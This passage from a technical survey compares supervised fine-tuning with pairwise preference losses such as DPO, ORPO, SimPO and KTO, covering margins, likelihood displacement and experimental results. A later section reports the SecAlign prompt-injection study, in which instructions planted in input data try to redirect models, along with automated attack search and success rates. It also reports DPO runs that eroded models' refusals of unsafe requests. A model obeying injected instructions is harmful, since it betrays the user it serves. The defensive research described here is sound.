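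### Prompts outside the dataset

Both losses are sums over the prompts in the dataset, so neither contains a term for any other prompt. If every prompt had its own parameters, training would leave the margins on new prompts unchanged. Because prompts share parameters, training also changes the margins on new prompts, but it does not always increase them.

The linear model from the previous section shows what the pairwise loss loses here. Let φ′_w and φ′_l be the features of a better and a worse response to a new prompt. One training step on an old prompt changes the margin on the new one by

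- η (φ′_w − φ′_l) · (φ_w − E[φ]) for SFT
- η g (φ′_w − φ′_l) · (φ_w − φ_l) for the Bradley-Terry loss

The second expression cannot be negative on the training pair itself, but it can have either sign on a new prompt because the two vectors differ. Suppose the judge preferred longer answers during training because they were more complete. If a new prompt asks for a single word, the longer answer is worse, and pairwise training shrinks the margin. The pairwise guarantee therefore covers only the training pairs. On other prompts, the effect on the margin depends on whether good responses differ from bad ones in the same way as in training.

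Some evidence suggests that margins and preferences carry over to similar prompts. SFT widened the margin on Hamdan and Yuret's science questions, which were outside the training set. Zhang and Ranganath also found SFT's predicted gain on 100 prompts from each dataset's test set, though they measured win rates and not margins. Both tests used new prompts of a familiar type. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles show that renaming the moves can be enough to make a prompt unfamiliar. For pairwise training, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested SecAlign on unfamiliar prompts.

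*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a gap between the training data and the prompts users send, which also change over time. It adds that a similar gap opens within a single response. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Every partial response therefore acts as a new prompt. SFT on y_w trains the model only on the openings of preferred responses, so if it begins an answer the way y_l begins, it has not been trained by this loss to recover. A pairwise loss includes the openings of y_l, but it only makes the rejected continuation less probable, without supplying a better one.

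## Losses that penalise the rejected response, and what the penalty costs

The common losses that penalise the rejected response differ in how strongly they penalise it and in how large the margin must be before the penalty fades. The penalty widens the margin on the pairs in the dataset, but it often lowers the probability of the preferred response too. When both responses become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses that no judge has compared.

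### The losses compared

In the table below, ℓ_w and ℓ_l are log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x), p_l is π(y_l|x), m is the margin and m_ref is the reference model's margin. A_w and A_l are the average log-probabilities per token of y_w and y_l. The third column gives the derivative of the loss with respect to ℓ_l (for ORPO and SimPO, with respect to A_l), which measures how strongly a training step lowers the probability of y_l. There, g is one minus the sigmoid in the formula.

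| Loss | Formula | Push on y_l | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −ℓ_w | 0 | None |
| Unlikelihood | −ℓ_w − α log(1 − p_l) | α p_l/(1 − p_l) | None |
| DPO | −log sigmoid(β(m − m_ref)) | βg | Above m_ref, with no upper limit |
| ORPO | −A_w − λ log sigmoid(log O_w − log O_l) | λg/(1 − P_l) | Higher odds for y_w, with no upper limit |
| SimPO | −log sigmoid(β(A_w − A_l) − γ) | βg | γ/β per token, then more at a fading rate |
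| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, δ − m) − λℓ_w | 1 if m is below δ, otherwise 0 | δ |
| KTO | 1 − sigmoid(β(r_w − z₀)) + sigmoid(β(r_l − z₀)) | βs(1 − s) | None, but r_w above z₀ and r_l below it |
| DPO plus SFT | −log sigmoid(β(m − m_ref)) − αℓ_w | βg | Same as DPO |

In the ORPO row, P = exp(A) is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and O is the odds P/(1 − P). In the KTO row, r_w and r_l are log-ratios to the reference model, z₀ is the baseline from the previous section, and s is the sigmoid that contains r_l.

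Unlikelihood training raises the probability that the model writes something other than y_l. For a whole response of ordinary length, p_l is so small that the push is negligible, as in ASFT, so developers usually apply the penalty to each token of y_l instead. The push on a token is then 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 99 at a probability of 0.99, so it is greatest for the tokens the model is most certain of. Many of these are ordinary continuations that also appear in y_w. If a token occurs at the same point in both responses and α is 1, the SFT term and the penalty balance when its probability is exactly 0.5. Training therefore makes the model uncertain about text that the two responses share. A loss on the margin doesn't have this effect on a shared opening, because the opening cancels out of the margin.

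DPO, ORPO and SimPO all put the difference between two scores into a log-sigmoid, whose gradient shrinks as the difference grows but never reaches zero. SimPO subtracts a margin γ from the difference, so the difference must be larger before the gradient shrinks by the same amount. If β is 2 and γ is 0.2, SimPO's loss falls to log 2 when y_w leads by 0.1 per token, which is 10 nats (units of natural log-probability) for two 100-token responses. Because SimPO averages log-probability over tokens, it can score y_w higher when the lengths differ, even if the model is far more likely to generate exactly y_l. For example, a 200-token y_w at −0.5 per token has a log-probability of −100, while a 100-token y_l at −0.7 per token has one of −70.

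The hinge loss applies a gradient of constant weight until the margin reaches δ, after which only its SFT term remains. With δ at 1, this happens once y_w is 2.7 times as probable as y_l. KTO's gradient on y_l is largest, at β/4, when the log-ratio of y_l equals the baseline, and it shrinks as the log-ratio moves above or below that. With β at 0.1, the gradient on a rejected response 50 nats above the baseline is only 0.007β, so KTO does very little to lower the rejected responses that have risen most.

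### A margin measured from the reference model

DPO's loss depends on how much the margin improves over the reference model's, so it can be low even when y_w is still less likely than y_l. Suppose the reference model gives y_l a log-probability 10 nats higher than y_w, and training improves the margin by 5 nats. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from its initial value of log 2 (about 0.693) to 0.474, but the log-probability of y_l is still 5 nats higher.

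Chen and colleagues prove how low the loss has to go. If the reference model favours y_l by c nats, the pair comes into the right order only when its DPO loss falls to −log sigmoid(βc). With β at 0.1, this gives:

| Reference model's lead for y_l | DPO loss at which the order changes | Push at that point, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 100% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 54% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 24% |
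| 50 nats | 0.007 | 1.3% |

They then trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how the models ranked the two responses in each of 1,000 training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened margins that were already positive. Released models do no better. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for instance, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of the validation pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, or 54% when Chen and colleagues averaged over tokens to reduce the effect of length. Perfect training would have reached 98% or 99% at the median value of β they considered.

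Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call the fading push premature satisfaction. About 45% of the reference margins they measured on UltraFeedback were negative, even for a model already trained with SimPO. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces m_ref in the DPO loss with max(0, m_ref), so when the reference margin is negative, the loss depends on the policy's own margin rather than its improvement over the reference. In the example above, with the margin at −5, this raises the push from 0.38β to 0.62β.

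With everything else equal, the change raised the share of evaluation pairs in the right order from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the resulting model won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with the DPO model. The gain is modest, and about four in ten pairs remained in the wrong order. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also depends on a stronger reference model and an extra target margin of 10 nats. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and the change to m_ref alone accounted for 4.7 of them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does when the judge's label is wrong and the reference model is right.

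Even the best model under the RLHF objective can favour y_l, because its margin is m_ref plus the reward difference divided by β. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if this margin is positive for every pair in the data.

That condition does not distinguish DPO from RLHF. If the data include the share of judges who prefer each response, the two methods have the same optimum, whether the margin at that optimum is positive or negative. If each pair has a single verdict, DPO has no finite optimum, however good the reference model is. The condition is still useful for identifying the pairs on which ideal training with either method would leave y_l ahead.

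Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. The reward term added only 0.20 nats on average, which implies a reward difference of 0.02. At that difference, y_w has a 50.5% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model, so their rewards are probably on too small a scale. A larger scale would reduce the failures but not remove them, because the reference margins had a standard deviation of about 47 nats. If these margins are roughly normally distributed and three in four judges prefer y_w, the reward term would add 11 nats and about 37% of pairs would still fail.

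They also tested how a poor reference model affects DPO. They fine-tuned the starting model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. DPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for their own method, constrained preference optimization. With an intact reference model and a different judge, their method led DPO by only 1.5 points, so it helps most when the reference model is poor.

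The method requires the relative margin to exceed an extra amount, which is proportional to

1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)

For whole responses with probabilities around 10⁻³⁰, this sum is about 10³⁰, and the loss would push at full strength no matter how good the model became. The formula works only with rescaled probabilities, such as averages over tokens. Yang and colleagues also tried replacing negative reference margins with zero, as HyPO does, and this scored 23.9% against 34.0% for their method. They give no score from the same judge for ordinary DPO with an intact reference model, so the comparison does not contradict HyPO's gain over DPO.

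A model can also get better at ranking pairs while its writing gets worse. Chen and colleagues compared Pythia's ranking accuracy with its win rate on 500 training prompts. Both rose early in DPO training, but as the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling. They suggest that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

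### Likelihood displacement

A pairwise loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. In the one-parameter example, the preferred response scores t, the rejected response 3t, and eight others 0, so the margin is −2t. SFT raised t, which ranked the rejected response above the preferred one. With no reference model and β = 1, the pairwise loss is log(1 + e^(2t)). This falls as t falls, so pairwise training lowers t indefinitely, and the preferred response loses probability.

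| | t = 0 | t = −0.25 | t = −1 | t = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of y_w | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.017 |
| Probability of y_l | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| Probability of each other response | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| SFT loss | 2.303 | 2.475 | 3.130 | 4.097 |

At t = −1, the margin is 2 and the model writes y_w about seven times as often as y_l. But the probability of y_w has fallen from 0.10 to 0.044, and the other eight responses have a combined probability of 0.95.

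The second parameter from the earlier example, u, raises only the score of y_w, but it does not help here because each pairwise step lowers t by twice as much as it raises u. The score of y_w, t + u, therefore keeps falling. The pairwise loss drives the probability of y_w towards zero, whereas SFT eventually made y_w almost certain in this model.

In the general linear model, a pairwise step changes log π(y_w|x) by

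ηg (φ_w − φ_l) · (φ_w − E[φ])

Apart from the factor g, this is exactly the amount by which an SFT step changes the margin. For a single pair, the two kinds of training therefore fail under the same condition, which is that y_l has more of the distinguishing quality of y_w than y_w itself (κ above 1). SFT then shrinks the margin, and pairwise training lowers the probability of y_w. When κ is below 1, one step of either kind raises the probability of y_w and widens the margin. With many pairs, a step on one pair also affects the others, so the probability of a preferred response can fall for other reasons too.

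Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall likelihood displacement and produced it in very simple conditions. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten prompts. These are some of the averages at the point of the largest fall:

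| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A fall in the preferred response's probability is harmless when Llama-3-8B replaces "Yes" with "yes", but training has reversed the meaning when OLMo-1B is trained to prefer "No" to "Never" and answers "Yes". Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or large datasets. Displacement also occurs with a single prompt and a one-token answer, so neither long responses nor large datasets are necessary to cause it.

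Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors that a model uses to score tokens. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way. In a toy version, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2 on a line, and a token's score is its position times the state h. At h = 0, the three are equally probable. "No" is to the right of "Never", so training raises h. At h = 1, "No" is 2.7 times as probable as "Never", but "Yes" has 84% of the probability.

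For longer responses, they derive a score called CHES from the model's internal vectors at each position. If φ_w and φ_l are the sums of these vectors over each response, the score is

φ_w · φ_l − |φ_w|²

This score equals −(φ_w − φ_l) · φ_w, which is the linear formula above with its sign reversed and without ηg and E[φ], so a high score predicts a fall in the probability of y_w. To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. Groups with higher scores always showed larger falls, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

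Yin and colleagues, who gave a three-response example in which DPO's loss was zero with 80% of the probability on a response outside the comparison, also measured displacement in practice. They trained small DeepSeek and Qwen models on 2,500 code pairs that differed in correctness or efficiency. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of y_w, y_l and similar responses, and those of y_l and its variants fell most. The log-probability of y_w fell even when training started from a model that had already been through SFT. They conclude that the probability went to the response that was already most likely under the model.

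Whether moving away from y_w matters depends on how good y_w is. They argue that it can only hurt if a task has an answer that tests can verify, but that for a quality like efficiency the model may move to something better. Their results partly support this. On correctness, adding DPO after SFT did not raise the share of problems solved within five attempts for any of six models. For the largest Qwen model, the share fell from 27.0% to 25.8%. On efficiency, adding DPO raised the share of correct solutions that beat the baseline's efficiency for five of the six models, but it sometimes reduced the number of correct solutions. For Magicoder, the share of problems with a correct and efficient solution fell from 21.0% to 18.4%.

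### Adding the SFT loss back

Adding the SFT loss with weight α can limit the fall in y_w under pairwise training, but in the one-parameter example no value of α both raises y_w and gives a positive margin, because the only parameter moves both responses. With α = 1, the combined loss is lowest near t = −0.25, where y_w has a probability of 0.084 and y_l has 0.051. y_w falls much less than under the pairwise loss alone, but it still ends below its starting value of 0.10. When α is above 5/3, the combined loss is lowest at a positive t, where y_l is more probable than y_w. At α = 10, the minimum is near t = 0.38, and y_l is more than twice as probable as y_w.

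A model with more parameters has room for a compromise. Let c be the inner product (φ_w − φ_l) · (φ_w − E[φ]), and suppose it is negative, as in the troublesome pairs. A small combined step changes

- the margin by η(g|φ_w − φ_l|² + αc)
- log π(y_w|x) by η(gc + α|φ_w − E[φ]|²)

Both changes are positive if α is between g|c|/|φ_w − E[φ]|² and g|φ_w − φ_l|²/|c|. In the one-parameter example, both limits equal 5/3 at the start, so no value of α works. With the second parameter, the limits are 0.13 and 8.3, so a wide range of values works.

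DPO multiplies both limits by β. With β at 0.1, the range becomes 0.013 to 0.83, so the common choice of α = 1 would shrink the margin on the first step. The limits also fall with g as training succeeds, so a fixed α tends to end up above the range, where the SFT term dominates.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the gradient. The total upward push on y_w is βg + α. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the SFT part is at least ten times the DPO part throughout training. They also plotted the combined loss for a reference model that gives y_w a probability of 0.4 and y_l a probability of 0.1. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss still behaved like DPO's. With α at 1, it favoured raising y_w and lowering y_l, and with α at 10 it pulled the model far from the reference. The right weight depends on β, the features of the pairs and the stage of training, so a value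 that works in one project may not work in another. The large gain from an SFT term in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments suggests that a good value can still be worth finding.

Another approach is to intervene only when y_w has fallen. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid when the probability of y_w drops below its reference value. Cho and colleagues point out that its loss can still reach its minimum by driving y_l to zero, whatever happens to y_w. Their own method, bounded DPO, limits what the loss can gain from y_l. It replaces π(y_l|x) in the DPO loss with the mixture

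λπ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x)

With λ at 0.5, this can never fall below half of the reference probability. Driving the probability of y_l to zero therefore improves the difference inside the loss by at most 0.69 nats before multiplication by β, and any further improvement has to come from raising the probability of y_w. For a dataset with one pair, Cho and colleagues prove that y_w keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises. The proof does not extend to datasets with more pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

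Yin and colleagues instead let the weights change during training. Their loss is a × L_DPO + (1 − a) × L_SFT, where a is the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities. SFT dominates at first, and DPO gains weight as the model becomes more confident. In their measurements, the probability of y_w rose on both tasks, and that of y_l fell quickly early in training. However, SFT can still push y_w up more than DPO does even when DPO has most of the weight. If β is 0.1 and a has reached 0.9, DPO's push on y_w is at most 0.09, while SFT's is 0.1.

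Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three terms. An SFT term with weight 0.1 raises y_w. A modified hinge loss on the margin stops at a hard limit of 1.5. The third term protects the rejected response, on the grounds that it often contains good grammar and partly correct reasoning. For each token of y_l, this term is

0.1 × [log(1 + exp(−log π(token) − 1.25))]^2.5

It is 0.04 for a token with probability 0.29 and 2.1 for a token with probability 0.01, so it pushes the probabilities of very improbable tokens back up.

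The protective term conflicts with the hinge term. In the paper's gradient analysis, the margin is a difference between average log-probabilities per token. Even if every token of y_w had a probability of 1, a margin of 1.5 would require the tokens of y_l to have a geometric mean probability of 0.22, where the gradient of the protective term already noticeably opposes that of the hinge term. The hinge term will therefore rarely reach zero, and training settles where the two gradients balance.

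Afanasyev and Iov first ran SFT on a third of UltraFeedback and then used the rest to compare three losses. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10:

| Training | Llama3.2-3B: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard | Gemma3-4B: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.56, 7.5 | 5.40, 32.1 | 4.71, 7.6 |
| Then DPO | 4.92, 11.1 | 5.30, 39.0 | 5.15, 11.8 |
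| Then SimPO | 4.22, 7.6 | 5.72, 25.8 | 5.03, 0.7 |
| Then SLIME | 5.49, 9.7 | 5.93, 39.8 | 6.15, 13.1 |

SLIME scored best on MT-Bench with all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher than SLIME with Llama, and SLIME's leads with Qwen and Gemma were within the margins of error. Removing the SFT term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the protective term lowered it to 5.74.

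These results support keeping some SFT in the loss, but they do not show that SLIME prevents displacement. Afanasyev and Iov blame SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on a falling probability of y_w, but they do not report the probabilities. SimPO also ran with the same settings on every model, so poor tuning could explain the collapse. SLIME has several settings of its own, and the experiments used a single random seed.

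### Changing the pairs or the optimiser

An SFT term offsets displacement that a bad pair has already caused. Removing such pairs can work better, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself and preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Much of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Both refusals became less likely, and part of the probability they lost went to harmful answers.

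Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. DPO also worked properly on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models. This suggests that the pairs caused the damage, and that a penalty on y_l is safest when the two responses differ in the quality the developer cares about. However, filtering discards at least 85% of the data, including the close comparisons that would teach a model finer distinctions.

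Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the loss and the data and change the optimiser. They study a classifier with fixed features, in which pushing down a rejected class amounts to ordinary training with a negative learning rate. The error is the difference between the model's probabilities and the label. One step multiplies each component of the error by

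1 − ημλ

Here μ is the squared length of the features and λ is the curvature of the loss in that component's direction. Errors shrink when η is positive. If it is negative, they grow, fastest where the curvature is greatest, and probability moves to the class the model already favours most. Ren and Sutherland had called this the squeezing effect.

Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a point shifted a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In the classifier, this adds a term in λ² to the factor above. If the shift has the right sign, this term slows the growth of errors on rejected classes. Luo and colleagues shift only the model's last layer, which adds 2–3% to training time. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of preferred responses and kept the probability of the most confident response from rising, as the theory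 predicts.

The gains in quality were smaller and depended on ρ. On HH-RLHF, Pythia's win rate over the SFT model rose from 70.5% with ordinary DPO to 72.3% with the best ρ, but three other values gave 65.5% to 69.5%. On Reddit summaries, the best value raised the win rate from 84.2% to 89.6%. With Mistral-7B, the method added 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT:

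| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with sharpness-aware minimisation | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on pairs with low CHES scores | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Ordinary DPO did far less harm here than in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where the same model dropped 26 points, so the severity of displacement depends heavily on training settings. The test percentages are based on 65 prompts. On these, sharpness-aware minimisation alone produced three more refusals than DPO, filtering produced five more, and the combination produced eleven more. The ranking was the same on the larger set of training prompts. On this evidence, choosing pairs that clearly differ helps more than changing the optimiser, and the two work well together.

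## Experiments that compare the two kinds of training

When researchers train one model with SFT and another with a pairwise loss, the results should depend on how similar y_w and y_l are. If the responses have little in common, a pairwise loss can lower the probability of y_l with little effect on y_w. If they share most of their features, SFT on y_w tends to raise the probability of y_l as well, as in Hong and colleagues' pilot, and a pairwise loss risks likelihood displacement.

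The outcome should also depend on the test. Some tests check which of two given answers has the higher log-probability under the model. A pairwise loss trains almost exactly this comparison, so it has an advantage on these tests. In other tests, the model writes its own answer and a judge or a program scores it. That answer is usually neither y_w nor y_l, so a wider margin between them may not improve it.

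Few of these experiments change only the loss. The models often also differ in learning rate, starting point or number of trainable weights, and any of these could cause a difference in their results.

### Two responses with nothing in common

*SecAlign*, a study of prompt injection, is close to an ideal case for the penalty. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues took instructions from a public dataset, each with some data to work on, and inserted an instruction from another example into that data. The dataset's answer to the user's instruction is y_w, and its answer to the inserted instruction is y_l. In one pair, y_w is a Python function that checks for prime numbers, and y_l is a sentence about whether dinosaurs exist. They needed no judge because the way they built each pair determines which response is better.

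They compared DPO on these pairs with StruQ, an earlier defence that runs SFT on y_w alone. The main test used 208 prompts with a planted instruction to print a particular word. An attack succeeded if the response began with that word. The best simple, hand-written attacks worked 51% to 90% of the time on undefended models. SFT cut this to at most 4% and DPO to zero, so for simple attacks SFT was nearly enough. The difference appeared with attacks that use an automated search to find their wording. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack on each model, and win rates against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval 2 as a measure of usefulness:

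| Model | Attack success: no defence | SFT | DPO | Win rate: SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% | 70.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% | 80.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama-7B | 97% | 60% | 14% | 54.6 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 41% | 1% | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 43% | 9% | 68.8 | 68.9 |

At an average log-probability of −140, the SFT model would never write a rejected response by chance, so it may seem odd that DPO's further drop to −300 should matter. But an attack changes the prompt, and every probability changes with it. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues tracked the log-probability of the attacker's desired response during one kind of search on Llama3-8B-Instruct. On the SFT model it quickly rose to nearly zero. On the DPO model it was lower at the end of the search than it had been at the start on the SFT model. The wider margin seems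 to act as a reserve that an attacker has to use up. (The link is loose, though, since this particular search succeeded in only 4% of cases against that SFT model.)

The two methods differ in more than the loss. The researchers report using LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for the DPO models, which freezes the original weights and trains a set of added ones, here less than 0.5% of the total. For the last three models in the table, the DPO learning rate was 10 to 80 times the SFT one. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so the ratio alone does not show that either method had an unfair advantage. These three models also went through a round of ordinary SFT before DPO, while StruQ started from the pretrained model. That last difference is absent for the two Instruct models, where both methods started from the same chat model, and the gap is still large.

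Further runs on Llama-7B suggest that poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. DPO with learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ beat the best SFT result, and five repeated runs gave similar scores. A model trained with DPO on 20% of the data also resisted attacks better than one trained with SFT on all of it. These runs don't separate the effect of the loss from that of LoRA. Doing so would require training an SFT model with LoRA on the same examples.

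Comparing pairwise losses with one another avoids some of these problems. On Llama-7B, the researchers replaced DPO with ORPO and KTO, tuning the learning rate for each. The SFT row comes from the main experiment, with the same model and the same attack:

| Training | Attack success | Win rate | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 54.6 | |
| ORPO | 34% | 54.8 | 6 |
| DPO | 15% | 56.1 | 8 |
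| KTO | 9% | 55.8 | 40 |

ORPO is the closest of the three to SFT, because it keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty with a weight of only 0.1. Its attack rate was also the closest to that of SFT, as one would expect if the penalty on y_l provides the protection.

KTO's result is more surprising because KTO scores each response separately, and such losses did worse than pairwise ones in Gorbatovski and colleagues' larger experiment. Resisting an attack may depend more on how improbable y_l is than on the gap between its probability and that of y_w, which would favor a loss that pushes y_l below a fixed baseline. But KTO's lead over DPO is about a dozen of the 208 prompts, and KTO took five times as much computing time.

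Later attacks have weakened defences of this kind, a possibility the researchers had acknowledged.

### Tests that score a ranking

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) compare SFT and DPO with most settings matched. They wanted a model that could recognise whether a legal answer follows from the passages supplied with the question, and that would prefer a refusal when the passages are insufficient. They trained Ministral-8B on 2,540 pairs, 1,600 on general topics and 940 on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Both versions used the same LoRA settings, learning rate and number of epochs, but the SFT version trained only on the preferred responses.

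A test pair counts as correct if the model gives y_w a higher log-probability than y_l. The legal test uses the average log-probability per token instead. The score is the share of pairs with a positive raw margin, and random guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 373 pairs | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal, 156 pairs | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

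SFT put 13 more general pairs and 3 more legal pairs in the right order, compared with 59 and 55 for DPO. This is some of the most direct evidence that SFT on preferred responses can leave the margin on new prompts almost unchanged. Franzone and colleagues give the expected explanation, that nothing in the SFT loss discourages the model from raising the probability of y_l along with that of y_w. The scores are consistent with this, but they would look the same if SFT had barely changed the probability of either response.

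SFT may have changed little because the matched settings do not suit the two losses equally well. The researchers chose the learning rate and other settings by searching with DPO. Their SFT loss, as written, also averages over the prompt tokens, which developers normally mask. The prompts include retrieved passages, so if a 94-token answer follows a 900-token prompt, less than a tenth of the tokens in the loss belong to the answer. SFT may have mostly trained the model to predict legal text.

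Another problem with the legal test is that refusals in the original pairs were about 11 tokens long and answers about 100, so a model could rank many pairs by length. To prevent this, Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses. It replaced the rejected refusal with a confident answer written without the passages when the passages contained the answer, and replaced the preferred refusal with a longer one when they did not.

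They rewrote the test pairs in the same way. A model could therefore score well without checking the passages, by favouring every refusal and avoiding the style Ministral uses when told to ignore the passages. These two kinds of pair make up 138 of the 156 test pairs.

Much of DPO's 33-point lead over SFT may come from training pairs that resemble the test pairs in style. On a larger set of 280 rewritten pairs, DPO on the original legal pairs raised the score only from 59.3% to 61.9%, while DPO on the rewritten pairs raised it to 81.8%. The 12-point lead on the general test is more trustworthy, because that test's pairs were not rewritten and DPO scored between 71.6% and 72.7% with three random seeds.

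Even that lead is only in ranking given answers, which is what DPO trains. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the model writes better legal answers. Testing only ranking is reasonable for a reward model, which is used to rank answers, but a developer who wants a legal assistant would learn little from it.

A ranking test does not favour DPO if the two responses are the only ones possible. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They had 283,011 training examples and used the correct label as y_w and the wrong one as y_l. These are the best accuracies on 40,430 validation examples:

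| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT for 3 epochs, then DPO | 89.77% |
| SFT for 9 epochs, then DPO | 90.05% |

The differences are small, and each result comes from a single run. Feng and Yang suggest that DPO could match SFT because the preference signal closely resembles the ordinary labels. With only two possible responses, SFT is itself a pairwise loss. The paper writes the DPO loss without a reference model, so its only difference from the SFT loss is that it multiplies the score difference by β. With β at 0.2, a score difference of 5 gives the same loss under DPO as a difference of 1 does under SFT. Both losses train the same comparison at different scales, so the experiment cannot show what a rejected response adds.

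Training all the weights instead of using LoRA raised accuracy by 2.2 points for SFT and 1.6 points for SFT followed by DPO. Adding DPO raised it by 0.2 points with full training and 0.8 with LoRA. In this small model, the choice between LoRA and full training affected accuracy more than the choice of loss. That is a reason for caution about the *SecAlign* comparison, although DPO won there while training far fewer weights.

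### Tests that score what the model writes

A model can pass some safety tests by writing badly. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues ran a second test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using 9,100 prompts that each contained a different planted task. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the attacks succeeded. It also compared each model's answers with the undefended model's when there was no attack, and a usefulness score of 50 means they were equally good.

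| | No defence | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at the start of the data | 54.7% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| Attack in the middle | 39.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Attack at the end | 64.0% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Usefulness | 50.0 | 18.9 | 46.6 |

Attacks succeeded clearly less often against the SFT model than against the DPO model. But the SFT model also often failed to carry out the user's instruction, so its low attack rate can be partly explained by a general failure to follow instructions, including planted ones. The DPO model was somewhat less secure but kept nearly all of its usefulness.

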